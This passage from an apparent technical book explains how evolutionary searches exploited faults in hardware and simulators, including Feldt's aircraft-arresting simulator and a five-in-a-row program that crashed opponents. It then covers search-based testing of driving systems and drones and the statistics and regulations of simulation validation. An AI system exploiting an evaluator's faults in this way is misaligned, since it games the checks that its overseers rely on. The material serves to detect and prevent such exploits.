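He then worked out which cells the circuit needed. Only about half of the circuit had connections that could lead to the output. He also fixed cells at constant values one after another, keeping each change that did no harm, and found that 32 cells were essential. Several of these had no connection through which they could influence the output. Fixing one such cell badly disrupted the circuit, although no other cell used the result of its logic function.

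These cells must have affected their neighbours through a route that the circuit diagram doesn't show. Thompson suggested the shared power supply or electromagnetic coupling, but did not establish which. Engineers normally design digital circuits so that such effects don't matter, but the genetic algorithm had no such constraint, so selection kept whatever helped on that particular chip.

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* points out that circuits evolved on physical hardware can also exploit stable features of their surroundings outside the chip that the experimenter never specified. The paper's title refers to a circuit that was meant to generate an oscillating signal but instead picked up radio waves from a nearby computer.

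Thompson's circuit was sensitive to temperature. During the search, the chip's case had stayed within 5 degrees of 31.2°C, and the circuit worked perfectly over that range. He warmed the chip to 43.0°C with a light bulb and cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows. At each extreme, the output for one of the two tones became unsteady, briefly jumping to the wrong voltage. The circuit's timing depended entirely on the speed of its own components, which changes with temperature.

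The evolved circuit also depended on its position on the chip. When Thompson loaded the final population into a different 10-by-10 region, the best circuit's score fell by about 7%. Another member of the population scored within 0.1% of perfect in the new region, and 100 more generations, or about seven hours of testing, restored perfect performance. Thompson moved the circuit only within the same chip and discussed what might happen on others, though retellings sometimes say he moved it to another chip.

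So the variety left in the population was useful after the move, and keeping only the best circuit would have lost it. When he moved the new population back, the best circuit again got worse, but another one worked perfectly.

Thompson's circuit had no reality gap because it was scored on the physical hardware. It still performed worse when conditions changed, much as the 90-degree turner did outside its noiseless simulator. Both had adapted to something that stayed the same in every test. Thompson's circuit had adapted to a real property of the chip and the room, so no improvement in accuracy would have exposed this dependence.

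To remedy this, Thompson proposed applying Jakobi's random variation in hardware. He planned to test each candidate on about ten chips from different production batches, held at different temperatures and run at different supply voltages, and to score it on how well it worked across all of them. The chips would run in parallel, so the search would take no longer. Thompson thought the plan had a good chance of working but did not promise success, because ten chips cannot cover every combination of temperature, voltage and manufacturing differences.

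## Aircraft arresting gear and the use of evolution to find faults

When a search exploits a flaw, the designer can learn that the flaw exists. In the late 1990s, Robert Feldt of Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden was evolving control software for the cable that stops a landing aircraft, and the search exposed a fault in his simulator. He then built a tool that deliberately searches for software faults. Engineers now test driving systems and drones in a similar way, and a faulty simulator can mislead their searches too.

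### Stopping an aircraft of unknown weight

An arresting system catches an aircraft's hook with a cable attached to two drums of tape, and a computer sets the brake pressure on the drums. In *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming*, Feldt (1998) evolved programs to choose this pressure. Genetic programming is a genetic algorithm whose candidates are computer programs. In the simulator, each program set the pressure anew for every 10 metres of cable.

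The aircraft weighed between 4,000 and 25,000 kg and arrived at 30 to 100 metres a second, with at most 88.1 million joules of kinetic energy. The program had to meet four requirements:

- stop the aircraft within 335 metres, as close as possible to a target point
- keep the force in the cable or tape to 360 kilonewtons
- keep the pilot's deceleration to 2.8 g, or 2.8 times the acceleration of gravity
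- keep the force on the hook below a limit that depended on the aircraft's mass and speed.

The task is hard because the aircraft's mass is not given to the program as an input. Stopping the aircraft with the most kinetic energy, 88.1 million joules, in 335 metres takes an average force of about 263 kilonewtons. That force slows a 25,000 kg aircraft at 1.1 g, but it would slow a 4,000 kg aircraft at 6.7 g. The program has to calculate the mass from how the drums turn during braking.

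The fitness function added up penalties, so a perfect program scored zero. If the aircraft ran past 335 metres, the program received 80% of the maximum penalty for that requirement, plus up to 20% more depending on how fast the aircraft was still moving. The extra penalty helped the search improve programs gradually, because a program that almost stopped the aircraft did better than one that barely braked. In some runs, stopping far from the target point also brought a small penalty. Feldt scored the other requirements similarly and summed the penalties over 25 landings. Each run had 1,000 programs and lasted 200 generations.

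### Good results that came too early

Lehman and colleagues report that Feldt expected to wait many generations for a good program. Nearly perfect programs appeared almost immediately, and they seemed to stop even heavy bombers smoothly. He found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he began to suspect the simulator.

In their account, the cause was numeric overflow. A computer stores an ordinary integer in a fixed number of bits, and a result that is too large rolls over like a car's mileage counter. Eight bits can hold the numbers from 0 to 255. If a program calculates a force as 16 × 15, it correctly stores 240. But it stores 16 × 16, which is 256, as 0, and 16 × 17, which is 272, as 16. Pressing slightly harder on the brakes can therefore make the recorded force drop from nearly the maximum to nothing.

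A recorded force of zero means no deceleration for the pilot and no strain on the hook or the cable. A program that braked hard enough to wreck the aircraft could therefore get a perfect score on these measures.

Feldt's doctoral thesis, *Biomimetic Software Engineering Techniques for Dependability* (2002), describes the fault differently. In this account, the programs returned "not a number", a value that computers use for undefined results such as zero divided by zero, and the simulator mishandled it.

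The thesis is probably more reliable on the details, since Feldt wrote it much closer to the event. It also fits the published set-up, which ran in Java and let the programs use floating-point numbers. In Java, a floating-point number that grows too large becomes infinity, not zero, and infinity minus infinity gives "not a number".

This version would also explain why the aircraft appeared to stop, which it could not have done with zero force. Any test of whether "not a number" is greater than another value returns false, so if the simulator penalised stopping distances greater than 335 metres and decelerations greater than 2.8 g, "not a number" would have avoided both penalties. Neither account describes the code in enough detail to confirm this.

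Soon every program in the population used the exploit, so Feldt found the fault easily by following one simulated landing step by step. He corrected it, checked the simulator for similar faults and started again.

Feldt's published results show that the early success was suspicious. He tested 80 evolved programs, each the best of its run, on 10,000 landings. The programs failed 13% of the landings on average, ranging from 3.9% for the best program to 36% for the worst.

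Feldt evolved many programs to see whether they could cover for each other's mistakes by majority vote. Of the 120 possible groups of three from the best ten programs, 41 failed less often than their best member. In the most successful group, failures fell from 559 to 444. But voting can't protect against an error in the simulator, because every program has adapted to the same simulator. Feldt therefore calls the evaluation environment a single point of failure.

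### Other faults that came to light by accident

A search can also reveal a fault by being unusually slow. In another case from the 2018 collection, David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen evolved neural networks to move a simulated robot arm to a target. Progress was slower than usual, and the main motor, which rotated the arm around its vertical axis, turned out to be disabled. The networks had still learned to turn the arm by swinging it and using its momentum. A designer who checked only whether the arm reached its targets might never have noticed the disabled motor.

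Repairing one fault often exposes another. William Punch worked with physicists to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon, and the search put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists patched their energy model to prevent this, but the next search found very low energies by violating a different physical law. The physicists then ended the collaboration.

They might have needed several more rounds, because a search for one winner reveals only the most rewarding fault. Suppose the simulator in the running example has three faults that let a robot score 40, 25 and 12 metres, while driving without exploiting a fault scores 7.5. The designer has to repair all three before a robot that exploits none of them can win, and the second fault may not appear until the first is repaired. Finding no fault after one repair is encouraging only if the new search is at least as thorough as the one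 that found the repaired fault.

Evolution has also found a fault in other people's programs. In 1997, Miikkulainen's students at the University of Texas at Austin wrote programs to play five-in-a-row on an infinitely large board. One student's evolved neural network often won by placing a piece extremely far away. Its opponents enlarged their stored boards to include the new piece, ran out of memory and crashed. A board of 100,000 by 100,000 squares would need 10 gigabytes at one byte per square.

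### From an accident to a method

Feldt next used evolved programs to examine the task itself. *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases* (Feldt, 1999) tested 400 evolved braking programs on the same 10,000 landings and mapped how many programs failed on each landing.

The programs braked light, fast aircraft too hard for the pilot. Heavy, fast ones ran past the end or overloaded the hook. Odd clusters of failures also appeared in the middle of the map, just below certain combinations of mass and speed. Feldt traced them to the requirements, which gave the hook's limit only for those combinations. He suggested asking the client whether a smooth formula would be better. No program exceeded the cable's limit, so a weaker, cheaper cable might be enough.

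These conclusions depend on how well the evolved programs represent the ones people would write. Feldt warns that the map might look different if the programs had been able to store and use information from earlier in the landing.

In his thesis, Feldt instead evolved tests for software that people write. His prototype, WiseR, built tests from small pieces of code and rewarded them for doing something new, such as causing an unfamiliar error or breaking a stated requirement. The developer then decided whether the program's response was correct.

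Feldt tried WiseR on a short function meant to return the largest item in a list, with a deliberate mistake that made it ignore the last item. WiseR first found that an empty list caused an error. It then produced a list of two numbers, −196,424,314 and 837,355,386, for which the function returned the smaller one. In later tests, the function also failed when a list mixed numbers with text.

This shows how the tool works but not that it needs evolution. Half of all random lists of two different numbers have the larger one last, so random testing would have found the planted bug just as easily. Feldt did not compare evolution with random testing. He also warns that a large number of automatic tests can give a false sense of security.

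Guided search has a clearer advantage when failures are rare. Suppose a program fails only when a 16-bit input equals exactly 10,000. A random test has one chance in 65,536 of hitting it. If the tester scores each input by its distance from 10,000, an input of 9,000 scores better than one of 4,000, and the search can move towards the failure in small steps. A tool can often calculate these distances from the conditions in the program's code.

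Several early tools worked this way. Feldt describes Gadget, a tool by Christoph Michael and Gary McGraw that searched for inputs that would make a program run as many parts of its code as possible. A genetic algorithm did best on a 2,046-line program from an autopilot, but another search method did better on highly complex artificial programs. Nigel Tracey and colleagues searched a real safety-critical system for inputs that triggered error conditions.

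Lehman and colleagues credit Feldt's experiment with inspiring some of the important early work in what is now called search-based software engineering. One branch of the field, search-based testing, treats each test as a candidate and scores it by how close it brings the system to failure.

### Evolving roads for a lane-keeping system

A lane-keeping system steers a car so that it stays between the markings. To test one, engineers can evolve roads:

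1. Encode each road as a list of numbers, for example one curvature for every 25 metres, and have a program turn the list into a smooth road.
2. Reject roads that cross themselves, leave the map or bend more sharply than the rules allow.
3. Let the lane-keeping system drive each remaining road in a simulator, and record the car's position.
4. Score the road by the smallest gap between the car and the edge of its lane. The smaller the gap, the better the road is as a test.
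5. Copy and vary the roads with the smallest gaps, and go back to step 2. Stop when the car leaves its lane or the computing time runs out.

A car 2 metres wide in the middle of a 4-metre lane has 1 metre to spare on each side. Suppose this gap shrinks to 0.7 metres on a road with one bend and to 0.3 metres on a road with a right-hand bend followed closely by a left-hand one. The car passes both tests, so a pass/fail score would be the same for both roads. Measuring the gap shows that the second road is worth varying. Its offspring may have tighter bends or less straight road between them, until the car cannot recover from one bend before it reaches the next.

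The limit on curvature keeps the test fair. On a flat road, a car travelling at speed v around a bend of radius r needs a grip of at least v²/(gr). At 20 metres a second with a grip of 0.8, the radius has to be at least 51 metres. Any car with that grip would slide off a 30-metre bend at that speed. Sliding off is a legitimate failure if the system also controls the speed, because it should have slowed down, but if the system only steers, the failure doesn't show how well it steers.

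In 2019, Alessio Gambi, Marc Mueller and Gordon Fraser evolved networks of virtual roads with a tool called AsFault. AsFault caused up to twice as many lane departures as random testing on the two driving systems they tried.

Counting departures can be misleading, however, because many evolved roads are near copies that expose the same weakness. DeepHyperion, a 2021 tool, addresses this by using MAP-Elites to sort roads into cells by features such as the number of bends. Engineers can then see which kinds of road cause failures.

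Testing the software on every road in a large collection after each change takes too long. *ICST Tool Competition 2025* (Birchler, Klikovits and colleagues, 2025) describes the first competition at the ICST software-testing conference for tools that choose which simulated tests to run. The organisers compared five tools by different authors with each other and with a baseline method.

Choosing which roads to test can save time. At three minutes a test, 1,000 roads take 50 hours. If the car fails on 100 of them, testing 200 at random takes 10 hours and finds about 20 failures. A tool that picks roads where the car fails twice as often finds about 40 in the same time. But such a tool has usually learned from old failures, so it may skip roads where a software update has caused new failures.

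*The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics in Cost-Effective Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also looks at which properties of a test make it worth running, including how the vehicle moves as well as the shape of the road. That seems sensible, because the same bend may be easy for a car that enters it steadily and difficult for one still recovering from the previous bend.

### Starting from a real flight

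Tests for drones usually vary the obstacles instead of the road. The score might be the smallest distance between the drone and any obstacle, and the search moves, turns or resizes the obstacles to reduce that distance.

Sajad Khatiri, Sebastiano Panichella and Paolo Tonella proposed in 2023 to start such a search from the log of a real flight. Their tool, Surrealist, first adjusts the simulation until the simulated drone closely reproduces the logged flight. It then changes the conditions in small steps to make the flight harder. In their experiments, small changes exposed unstable and potentially unsafe flying, and some caused crashes.

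When the search starts from a flight log, the simulator has already matched the physical drone at least once under nearly the same conditions. A simulated crash close to the logged flight is therefore more believable than one in an arbitrary arrangement of obstacles. The evidence weakens as the search moves away from the logged flight, and the search may miss failures unlike any recorded flight.

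### Crashes that no real vehicle would have

A search for crashes can exploit a simulator just as a search for good controllers can, because it favours roads on which the simulator underestimates the gap. It may find a seam between two pieces of road that jolts the wheels, or an integration error that makes the car jump sideways.

Such false failures can outnumber genuine ones. Suppose the physical car would leave its lane on 50 of 10,000 roads, and a fault in the simulated road surface makes the simulated car leave its lane on another 150. If the simulator also reproduces all the real failures, only a quarter of the reported failures are genuine. An evolutionary search could lower that proportion. If roads that are closer to triggering the fault also bring the car closer to the edge of its lane, the search will breed from those roads until most of the population triggers the fault.

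A simulator can also miss real failures. Feldt notes that his model of the arresting system left out the inertia of the hydraulics and the stretching of the tape. Without that inertia, the simulated brakes could change pressure instantly, so a search for dangerous landings might have found a sudden full application of the brakes that the physical hydraulics could never produce. But if the stretching tape made a real aircraft bounce back and forth, no search in that simulator could have found the problem.

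False alarms waste engineers' time, but failures that the simulation misses can leave a dangerous system in use. Engineers can check a reported crash by watching it, repeating it with a shorter time step or trying a similar manoeuvre on a test track. When the simulation misses a failure, they have no crash to check, so tests on the physical vehicle have to include some cases that passed in simulation.

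### When the same test gives different results

A test is flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails although nobody has changed it. This can happen in a driving simulator when the physics, the graphics and the driving software run as separate processes. If the computer is busy, a steering command may arrive one time step late, and a car that barely stayed in its lane in an earlier run may cross the line.

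In a 2024 study, Mohammad Hossein Amini, Shervin Naseri and Shiva Nejati examined five test set-ups in two open-source simulators. They found that flaky tests were common and could significantly change the results of randomised test generators. They also trained classifiers to recognise a flaky test from a single run. In three set-ups, the classifiers' F1 scores, which account for both missed cases and false alarms, were 82% to 96%.

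Repeating each test several times, as with the *Q\*bert* network, is simpler but takes more computing time. A search that scores each road only once will also breed from some safe roads that looked dangerous by chance.

Two simulators can also give consistently different results, because each models tyres, sensors and contact differently. In 2021, Markus Borg and colleagues tested a pedestrian-detection system in two commercial automotive simulators. Their search found critical scenarios in both, but the same scenarios produced noticeably different safety violations and different movements of the cars and pedestrians in each simulator.

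In Zhou and colleagues' test of a can in a basket, the throw rates imply that PhysX and MuJoCo, at its default setting, disagreed on at least 86% of starting positions, if both used the same ones. This is an extreme case because the team had chosen the spot to study a known fault, so it is weak evidence of how often simulators disagree in ordinary driving tests.

Engineers can use disagreement between two simulators to filter out false alarms. Suppose the physical car would fail on 200 of 10,000 roads. Each simulator detects 90% of these failures and wrongly reports a failure on 5% of the safe roads, and their errors are independent.

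| Roads reported as failures | Real failures | False alarms | Share that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| By one simulator | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| By both simulators | 162 | about 25 | 87% |

Requiring the simulators to agree removes nearly all the false alarms but raises the number of missed failures from 20 to 38. The benefit shrinks if the simulators share a physics engine or the same simplified tyre model, because they will then often be wrong in the same cases.

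In 2025, Lev Sorokin, Matteo Biagiola and Andrea Stocco built this idea into the search with MultiSim, a method that runs each scenario in more than one simulator and prioritizes scenarios whose results agree. On average, the rate of failures that appeared in every simulator was more than half again as high as when searching in one simulator. Such checks don't replace a comparison with the physical vehicle, which rules on simulation evidence may also require.

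### Looking for the most likely failure

A search that scores scenarios only by how close they bring the system to failure does not favor likely accidents over absurd ones. It may turn up a drone crash in which five sensors fail in the same second, although a light gust at the wrong moment would also bring the drone down.

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely path to failure. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced it in 2015 to test ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision and tells them how to avoid it. They looked for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

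The method needs a model that gives the probability of each disturbance, such as a gust, a sensor error or a pilot's late response. The search chooses the disturbances at every time step, and a run's total reward has the form

R = Σ log p(xₜ) − penalty,

where p(xₜ) is the probability (or, for a continuous quantity, the probability density) of the disturbance at step t. The penalty is zero if the run ends in failure. Otherwise it is large, and it grows with the distance by which the system escaped. The search therefore has to cause a failure using disturbances that are as ordinary as possible.

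In a simple example, random steering errors push a car sideways in each of nine time steps. The pushes are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 cm, and the car crosses the line if they add up to 60 cm to the right. One push of 60 cm with no others would cause this, as would nine pushes of about 6.7 cm each.

For a bell curve, the log-probability of a push is a constant minus half the square of its size in standard deviations. The constant is the same for both paths, so it can be left out. This gives −6²/2 = −18 for the single push and −9 × 0.667²/2 = −2 for the nine small pushes together. The path of small pushes is therefore e¹⁶, or nearly nine million, times as likely as the single push, although a search for any failure would accept either.

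The difference affects what an engineer concludes. The search for any failure could report a single push of 60 cm or more to the right, which the engineer might reasonably ignore because its probability in a given step is about one in a billion. But the sum of nine pushes has a standard deviation of 30 cm, so the car drifts at least 60 cm to the right and leaves its lane in 2.3% of runs.

The size of the penalty for not failing also matters. An undisturbed run scores zero before the penalty, so a penalty of 10 would bring it to −10, which is better than the single large push (−18) but worse than the nine small pushes (−2). The designer can set the penalty low enough that very unlikely failures score worse than no failure, or high enough that any failure scores better.

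Adaptive stress testing can use search methods other than evolution. Lee and colleagues used a tree search, which tries sequences of disturbances and explores the promising ones further. In 2018, Mark Koren and colleagues applied adaptive stress testing to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The search controlled the pedestrians' movements and the sensor noise. Reinforcement learning with a neural network found collisions that were more likely to occur than those the tree search found, and it needed fewer simulator runs.

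The probability of failure depends on every path that leads to failure, not only the most likely one. The 2.3% in the example is the combined probability of all the paths that push the car over the line, most of which are less regular than nine equal pushes. Engineers have to sample many runs to estimate this probability for a real system.

The result also depends on the probabilities the designer chooses. In the example, the nine errors were independent and partly cancelled out. If low sun shifted the camera's estimate by the same amount in all nine steps, the errors would add up. Each push would still have a standard deviation of 10 cm, but the standard deviation of their total would be 90 cm, and the car would cross the line on the right in 25% of runs.

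## Designing safety tests for simple autonomous systems

Searching for failures shows engineers where a system breaks, but they also have to decide whether it is safe enough to release. Suppose a 30 kg delivery robot drives along pavements at up to 1.5 metres a second. Its controller is a small neural network that turns distance readings into two wheel speeds. An evolutionary algorithm tuned the network in a simulator, where each trial was a 100-metre stretch of pavement with lampposts, bins and pedestrians. A controller passed a trial if the robot reached the end within five minutes without a collision. Each controller was scored on how many of 100 trials it passed, and the best passed 97.

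### Why the winning score proves so little

Suppose the last generation held 100 controllers, each with a true failure rate of one in ten, and each was tested in 100 trials with its own randomly drawn pedestrians. The number of failures per controller would vary by chance around 10, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 3. The search picks the controller with the fewest failures, which on average will have about 3.3. So the luckiest of these controllers would be expected to score about 97.

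The size of this bias depends on how many candidates the search chose from. For equally good candidates whose random score errors follow a bell curve, these are the averages:

| Number of candidates | How much too good the best one looks |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 standard deviations |
| 100 | 2.5 standard deviations |
| 1,000 | 3.2 standard deviations |
| 10,000 | 3.9 standard deviations |

A single error has a 1% chance of exceeding 2.3 standard deviations, so the largest of 100 errors is usually near that. It is occasionally much larger, which raises its average to 2.5. The robot's bias is slightly smaller because a controller can't have fewer than zero failures. When the candidates differ in true quality, luck explains only part of the winner's lead.

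To remove the bias, the engineer can run the winner on trials that weren't used to select it. It will then fail about ten in 100 on average. The bias returns if the engineer tries 20 equally good versions and reports the best result. Even if every version had new trials, that result will look about 1.9 standard deviations too good, so the chosen version needs another set of new trials.

New trials in the same simulator are subject to the same simulation errors and use the same definition of success, so finding faults in either requires other checks.

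### Checking the robot in simulation

The engineer should start by watching the robot drive. If the simulator registers a collision only when the front bumper touches something, a controller might evolve to reverse through crowds. It would score very well, but the fault would be obvious on video. Watching also exposes a robot that drives through a lamppost. *EC surprising us again* points out that such faults are usually easy to find in virtual robots because the behaviour is visible, and that they could also occur in more opaque problems.

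Engineers who watch trials can miss small or rare errors. If a fault in the simulator's physics shortens the stopping distance by 10 cm, the robot seems to have good brakes. If a failure occurs in one trial out of 100, an engineer who watches 20 random trials has an 82% chance of missing it. Watching the trials with the smallest gaps between robot and obstacle improves the chance of catching it.

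Halving the time step detects errors in how the simulator advances the physics. Say the robot passes a lamppost with a gap of 12 cm at a time step of 10 milliseconds, 9 cm at 5 milliseconds and 7.5 cm at 2.5 milliseconds. Each halving shrinks the gap by half as much as the one before, so further halvings would shrink it by another 1.5 cm in total (0.75 + 0.375 + …), to 6 cm, half the original figure. If the results jump around instead of settling, the behaviour may depend on a numerical fault.

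When a test changes the simulator's physics, the controller must keep acting at the same intervals, or its reaction time will change too. When pedestrians are moving, tiny differences can grow until two runs look very different, so the engineer should compare failure rates over many trials instead of individual runs.

This check misses every error that does not shrink with the time step. For example, the hobby simulator that left mass out of its gravity calculation would have been just as wrong at any time step.

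A program can also check energy at every step without any information about the controller. If the motors deliver at most 200 watts, they can add no more than 2 joules in 10 milliseconds. Speeding up from 1.5 to 1.6 metres a second takes 4.7 joules, so a jump of that size in one step means something is wrong, unless the robot is going downhill or something has pushed it.

The same program can check that every stored number is within its possible range. A rule that continues the trial only if the energy gain is 2 joules or less would catch the value "not a number", whereas a rule that stops the trial if the gain is above 2 joules would let it through, as Feldt's aircraft simulator may have done.

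Energy checks don't catch a simulator that overestimates braking, because braking removes energy. The robot can stop from full speed in 14 cm with a grip of 0.8, but it needs 57 cm on wet leaves, where the grip is 0.2. If the simulator always uses 0.8, the simulated robot breaks no energy limit, but the physical robot may run into someone on wet leaves.

Varying the starting conditions would expose this problem if grip is one of the conditions varied. The engineer can change one condition at a time to see which ones matter, and then change them all together. This catches controllers that depend on a particular position or on exact timing, like the simulated racing cars that bounced around the track. However, even testing all 1,024 combinations of ten conditions with two values each would miss a condition nobody thought to include, such as a dog lead stretched across the pavement.

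An evolutionary search for the worst combinations of test conditions will find more failures than varying them at random. But those failures should not count towards an estimate of the failure rate, because the search picked the trials for being difficult.

The last check on the computer is to run the controller in a second simulator that the search never used, preferably one with a different physics engine. An exploit that relies on one engine's errors is unlikely to work in another. This check misses any fault the two simulators share, such as a map without kerbs. As with driving systems, a disagreement between the simulators doesn't show which one is right.

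The second simulator also loses much of its value if the engineer repeats the search until a winner passes. Suppose 90 of 100 winning controllers exploit a fault in the first simulator, and the second simulator exposes 81 of them. If the ten sound controllers all pass, nine of the 19 passing controllers are faulty. The engineer should repair the fault before searching again, and then repeat all the checks.

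### Taking the robot outside

The robot can pass all the tests so far and still slip on painted road markings if neither simulator includes them. Physical trials, at first with foam dummies instead of people, can reveal such omissions. Some trials should be a random sample of the conditions the robot will meet, because only those give an unbiased failure rate. Others should repeat cases where the simulated gap was small, cases where the two simulators disagreed, and cases that looked perfectly safe.

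Physical trials also measure how wrong the simulator is. Suppose the engineer repeats 30 simulated trials on a real pavement, and the differences between the measured and simulated gaps average zero, with a standard deviation of 8 cm. If the errors follow a bell curve, a simulated gap of 10 cm carries an 11% risk of contact, and a gap of 20 cm carries a 0.6% risk. The engineer could then count every simulated trial with a gap below 20 cm as a failure.

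The failures that physical trials miss are mostly rare ones, because there are never enough trials to reveal them. Evolved programs have also behaved differently under test inputs than in normal operation, so some of the evidence should come from ordinary deliveries.

### What a run without failures proves

Suppose the robot completes n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives

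n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3,

and because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three: no failures in n independent trials puts the failure rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence. A robot with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of such a clean run.

If the robot drives 20 km a day, it covers 200 stretches of 100 metres. The table shows how many failures would still be possible after a test with no failures.

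| Trials without a failure | Distance driven | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures the limit still allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 30 km | 1% | Two a day |
| 30,000 | 3,000 km | 0.01% | One every 50 days |

Even after 30,000 clean trials, a fleet of 100 such robots could have two failures a day.

One failure in n trials raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 4.7/n, so supporting a limit of 1% would take about 474 trials with only one failure. If engineers make a small change after each failure and restart the count, the robot can eventually pass by chance. A robot that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. If the engineers make 20 changes that have no effect and run 300 trials after each, the robot has a 63% chance of completing at least one set without a failure.

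The rule also requires independent trials. If the engineer drives each of 30 routes ten times, and the route alone decides whether the robot fails, the 300 trials count as only 30, and the limit is about 10%.

The result holds only for conditions like those tested. If 5% of the 300 trials took place in snow, that is only 15 trials, and 15 trials without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 18% in snow. (With so few trials, the 3/n estimate of 20% is slightly too high.) An average over all weather would not show this, much as the average score in *Q\*bert* did not show that there were two kinds of episode.

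Simulated trials are much easier to collect. A simulation as light as the one Montes-Gonzalez used for the e-puck could run 30,000 trials of this length in under five hours. But those trials put an upper bound only on the failure rate in the simulator. Whether that bound holds on the pavement depends on how closely the simulator matches real conditions, and regulators have begun to ask manufacturers for evidence of that match.

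### What regulators ask of a simulator

In June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body, adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The regulations set common safety requirements and a shared method for validating vehicles.

One text is a UN Regulation, for countries whose authorities approve vehicle types before sale. The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE, 2026), which hosts the forum, gives it the number 185. The other is a global technical regulation, which countries can turn into national rules. The proposal for it, UNECE's *ADS* (2026), requires manufacturers to combine virtual, track and real-world testing, to present a safety case (a documented argument that the system can do the whole driving task safely), and to monitor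 the vehicles after release. An amendment that UNECE listed on 10 June would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets detailed rules on simulation. A manufacturer that uses virtual tests to get a fully automated vehicle approved must show that the simulator is credible. It must also explore the simulator's inputs widely enough to find combinations that make the simulator unstable or unrealistic. This requirement is especially relevant to evolved controllers because evolutionary searches have often found such combinations by accident.

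The regulation also requires simulators with random elements to be able to repeat a run exactly, which helps with flaky tests. If the simulation's results are uncertain, the manufacturer must add safety margins, like the 20 cm gap for the delivery robot. But the regulation sets no general figure for how closely a simulation must match reality. The manufacturer chooses the tolerance and must justify it. The approval authority then assesses the documents and may carry out physical tests.

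NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), which grew partly out of the investigation into the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*, covers simulations of any kind. Its 43 requirements mostly concern what engineers must record and tell decision-makers. If somebody uses a simulator outside the range in which it has been compared with reality, the results must carry a warning that states which limit they exceeded, by how much, and the possible consequences. Reports must also include an estimate of the uncertainty or clearly state that none exists.

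The two documents differ in how much they demand for each of the robot's checks:

| Check | EU regulation | NASA standard |
|---|---|---|
| Watching the behaviour | Requires trained teams | Recommends training people to recognise unrealistic results |
| Halving the time step | Requires estimates of numerical error, which must be too small to affect validation | Recommends recording such estimates |
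| Energy and numeric limits | Requires consistency checks whenever the data allow them | Requires a record of warnings and error messages, with explanations |
| Varying the conditions | Requires a sensitivity analysis | Requires a record of any sensitivity analysis |
| Second simulator | Suggests comparing different modelling approaches where possible | Allows comparison with a more accurate simulation |
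| Physical trials | Requires comparison with the real world | Requires comparison with the real system or an acceptable alternative |

NASA's standard grades the evidence for a simulator from 0 to 4. For validation, level 1 means only that the concept is sound. Level 2 requires the simulator to compare favourably with measurements from a similar system. Level 3 requires measurements from the real system in a representative environment, and level 4 requires them from the real system in its actual operating environment, over its full range. A more accurate simulation that has reached the same level can replace the measurements. Engineers must determine and report the level, but the standard does not require any particular one. Tests of the delivery robot in a car park would probably support level 3 at best.

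These comparisons can still miss a narrow fault. NASA defines the validated range as the region that encloses all the points at which simulation and reality agreed. Suppose an engineer compares the simulated and physical robot at a wall for approach angles 5 degrees apart. The comparison has an 80% chance of missing a randomly placed fault one degree wide, even if the fault lies inside the validated range. An evolutionary search may have found that fault. The comparison should therefore include runs with the winning controller, because a hand-written one may never approach the wall in the same way.

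### Which systems fall outside the rules

The EU regulation applies to fully automated passenger and goods vehicles (categories M and N), such as cars, buses and lorries. It excludes automated lane keeping, which a separate UN regulation covers. UN Regulation 185 also covers two categories of light four-wheeled vehicles, L6 and L7.

A robot that delivers parcels on the pavement fits none of these categories. UNECE's *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that expert groups said delivery robots and urban shuttles may need a vehicle category in future. Warehouse carts, household robots and drones are also outside the road-vehicle rules, although product-safety or aviation law may apply to them. NASA's standard applies only to projects that NASA directs to use it, and NASA may adapt the requirements to each project.

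The role of simulation is not settled even for road vehicles. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, describes UN talks on letting manufacturers replace some required physical tests with virtual ones. Participants still have to agree on levels of credibility, safety margins, and the qualifications authorities need to judge such evidence.

Makers of small robots, such as delivery robots, can still borrow good tests from these rules. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added tests for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h. Testers take the smallest road user that the system can detect and place it behind a curve, at the top and bottom of ramps, and right beside the car before it starts.

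The 2022 regulation also includes a test for the opposite mistake: the vehicle must not brake hard for something it can safely drive over, such as a manhole lid or a small branch. A delivery robot needs a similar test, because a controller that stops for every leaf will rarely hit anybody but will deliver very few parcels.

### How much testing is worth paying for

Accurate simulations and physical trials both take a long time. Halving the time step nearly doubled the computing time of Montes-Gonzalez's simulation. If each physical trial takes six minutes, including putting the dummies back, 300 trials take 30 hours and 30,000 take 3,000 hours, or 375 eight-hour days. NASA acknowledges that engineers often have to trade accuracy for speed.

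Fast simulation can find many faults before anybody builds or damages a robot. Suppose a controller has 20 faults, and finding each one takes 20 hours of physical trials or one hour of simulation. If the simulator can reveal 15 of them and physical trials find the other five, finding all 20 takes 115 hours instead of 400. Even if false alarms took another 100 hours, the total would be 215.

The simulator cannot reveal the five remaining faults. After 15 repairs, the robot may pass every simulated trial, so managers will be most tempted to skip the physical trials when more simulation can no longer find the faults that remain.

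The engineer can save the higher accuracy for testing the winning controller. At the speed of the e-puck simulation, running the whole search with half the time step would add about five hours. Running only the winner through 1,000 one-minute trials at the shorter step would take about 16 minutes. The search could still exploit the longer step, but these trials would probably reveal it, and the engineer could then decide whether a more accurate search was worth the time.

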